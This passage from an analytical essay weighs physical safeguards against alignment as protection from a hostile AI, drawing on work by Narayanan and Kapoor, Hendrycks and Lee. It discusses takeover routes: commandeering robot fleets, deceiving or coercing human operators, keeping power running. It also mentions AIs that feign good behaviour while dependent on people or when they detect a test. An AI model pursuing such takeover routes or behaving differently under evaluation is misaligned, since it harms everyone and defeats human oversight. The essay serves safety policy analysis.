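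Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that such races are an old problem with known remedies. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies neglected safety when other people bore the consequences, and stopped when regulation made the companies bear them. They argue that more cautious self-driving car companies have done better. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence.

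These cases all involve accidents that people could see and blame on a company. If a robot taxi hits someone, its maker loses money. If a power company replaces its last human operators with an AI, the change may cause no harm for years, and the company saves their wages. The added danger appears only if the AI turns hostile, and the harm would then fall on everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that market forces did less to restrain social media companies, whose harms are hard to trace. Dependence on AI looks more like that case than a car crash, so regulators would have to act before there were any victims.

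Armies are under still more pressure, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Hendrycks and colleagues write that armed forces increasingly need AI weapons, and AI in their command systems, to remain strong. They describe keeping meaningful human control over such systems as a "wicked" problem, meaning that its requirements are unclear and each attempted solution may create new difficulties. They class training a model to refuse harmful requests as a well-defined technical problem. Lee ranks the two problems in the opposite order, although Hendrycks and colleagues also find wicked problems on the AI side, such as persuading countries to cooperate on controls.

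Lee considers military hardware the most important place to keep people in control. The proposal also faces the most resistance there, because jamming in Ukraine already gives both armies a reason to let drones fly without human operators.

### If people hand over control willingly

An AI may not need to defeat any safeguard to control robots. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI companies might put their AIs in charge of fleets of robots. They add that the longer AI takes to become dangerous, the more robots there will be for it to control.

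Lee told a reader that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He said the right response is to keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure, but acknowledged that people might lack the foresight and discipline to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident, because organisations don't give important work to systems that have failed at simpler work. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory.

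This process would catch an AI that is reckless or takes instructions too literally, but not one that behaves well only while it depends on people. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AIs to help detect lies. They may succeed, but this is research on AI models, not on machines. A company can safely decide how much control to give an AI only if it can tell what the AI would do with that control.

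### Proposals to limit robots

Lee suggests some physical limits for the longer term. Self-driving cars might have an override that lets a passenger take the wheel. If nobody can secure the cars against hacking, society might limit how many it allows on the road. He also suggests thinking carefully before deploying large numbers of capable robots.

Some of his readers went further. One proposed a ban on robots dexterous enough to do human maintenance work, both to keep computers dependent on people and to protect jobs. Another thought it would be enough to ban control of repair robots over the internet and require a human operator on site for every ten robots.

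The operator rule would cost less than a ban and still leave an AI dependent on many people. A fleet of 100 million robots would need 10 million operators at a time, or 30 million in total if they worked in three shifts. An AI that wanted to use the fleet against people would have to deceive, coerce or replace the operators. But the rule is hard to enforce. As the first reader replied, an inspector can't easily see whether a robot has a hidden wireless link, but can much more easily spot hands as capable as a person's. Any rule would also have to be enforced worldwide, including on people who would profit by breaking it.

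A ban would mean giving up far more. One critic in the comments compared Lee's proposal to burning a bed because there might be a monster under it, and argued that alignment would let people keep the benefits of automation. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes some of those benefits in an imagined care home of 2036, where robots carry water and change sheets, and the human staff finally have time to talk to the residents.

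Limiting self-driving cars would also lead to deaths. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If self-driving cars could prevent a quarter of those deaths, keeping them off the road for one year would result in 300,000 more deaths than allowing them. Those deaths would be fairly certain, while nobody knows how much the delay would reduce the risk from AI. Justifying such a limit would require much better evidence than anyone has now.

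Limits on humanoid robots are less disruptive today because few businesses rely on them, but this may not last. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. Once hospitals have rebuilt their routines around robots, a government would find it very hard to take the robots away.

A narrower limit might provide much of the safety for much less money. Governments could allow robots in care homes and warehouses but require human workers in the few jobs every AI depends on, such as running power stations and maintaining chipmaking machines. This rule would affect thousands of sites instead of millions of robots, and inspectors already visit many of those sites.

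### Why closing one route is not enough

Suppose a hostile AI has three independent ways to cause a catastrophe: through people, through networked machinery and through robots. Give each a 10% chance of success. These figures are invented. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

If engineers made robots perfectly safe and changed nothing else, the chance would fall only to

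1 − 0.9² = 19%

Closing one route completely would remove less than a third of the total risk. Halving the risk on all three routes would do more, bringing the total down to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). An AI that found one route closed might also put more effort into the others, which would raise the risk from each above 10%.

The result depends on the assumption that any one route is enough. Nuño, a sceptical writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people who fear an AI catastrophe tend to describe it as something that could happen in many different ways, and he is not sure they are right. A disaster may instead require several things to go wrong together. If a takeover required an AI to gain physical power, avoid being stopped and keep its computers running afterwards, with a 50% chance of each, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. Making any one of them impossible would reduce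 that chance to zero.

Lee's proposal is therefore better suited to preventing a lasting takeover than to preventing local harm. An AI could cause local harm in many ways, so blocking one achieves little. A lasting takeover, however, requires at minimum that someone or something keep the electricity on. Keeping people in that work could do more to prevent a takeover than securing any number of machines such as lawnmowers.

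Lee expects there to be billions of AIs, which creates another difficulty for him. If 1,000 hostile AIs each had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Defenders would learn something from failed attempts, but the more harmful AIs there are, the better the physical defences have to be, so he can't neglect measures that limit their number.

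### What physical safeguards have in their favour

Many of Lee's precautions are worth taking even if no AI ever turns hostile. People carried out the attacks on Natanz, the Ukrainian grid and Colonial Pipeline, and an air gap or a trained repair crew helps against human attackers too. A government can therefore fund these precautions without first settling whether superintelligence is possible. Limits on the number of robots, however, are useful mainly if AI is dangerous, apart from protecting jobs.

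Physical safeguards are also easier to test. An engineer can press a stop button and measure how long the robot takes to halt, and a power company can run its substations by hand for a day. These results don't depend on who might attack later. Tests of an AI model are harder to interpret, because a model may behave better when it detects a test than it does in real use. But security tests of a plant are also limited, because a team that fails to break in has shown only that its own methods don't work.

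Slower automation could gain a good deal of time. If the number of humanoids doubled every year instead of every six months, it would reach 100 million about five and a half years later than at the faster rate. That delay is far longer than the few months Kapoor and Narayanan expect from restrictions on AI models. The extra years would be valuable if researchers used them to learn how to check an AI's aims. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide time, as long as delay does not become the goal.

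### Using both approaches

The table compares the two approaches. "Controlling AI" covers both alignment and restrictions on who can build or obtain powerful models.

| | Securing machines and materials | Controlling AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control points | Millions of machines, but far fewer robot makers and DNA suppliers | A few leading developers and chip makers, plus everyone who has an open-weight copy |
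| Cost | Low for a stop switch, high for upgrading old plants, very high for a ban on capable robots | AI companies pay most of it, and users lose some useful abilities |
| Testability | Good for hardware, fair for software | Poor if a model can recognise a test |
| Against a much more capable AI | Software defences may fail quickly and hardware more slowly; neither stops an AI that people have put in charge | Sound alignment would still protect people; a hidden flaw could affect every copy at once |

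Neither approach is easier in every row. Controlling AI lowers the chance that a hostile AI makes an attempt, and securing machines lowers the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the chance of an attempt is 20% and the chance of success is 27.1%, the overall risk is about 5.4%. Halving either number brings it to 2.7%, and halving both brings it to about 1.4%. If halving each number is cheap and reducing it further is expensive, as often happens, it makes sense to split the money between the two approaches.

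Each approach also covers cases that the other misses. Alignment offers no protection from a terrorist's AI, but a DNA supplier can still refuse its order. An AI that runs a power station with the owner's permission already has access to the controls, so people's safety there depends mostly on the AI's aims.

The two can also conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some resilience measures, such as openly releasing powerful models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. An openly released model can help a waterworks find its security flaws, but it can help attackers find them too. One compromise is to give defenders access to a new model before its general release. Kapoor and Narayanan say that government testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. A few extra months might be enough for a software company to fix its flaws, but a waterworks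 with decades-old controllers and no security staff would probably need money and engineers as well as time.
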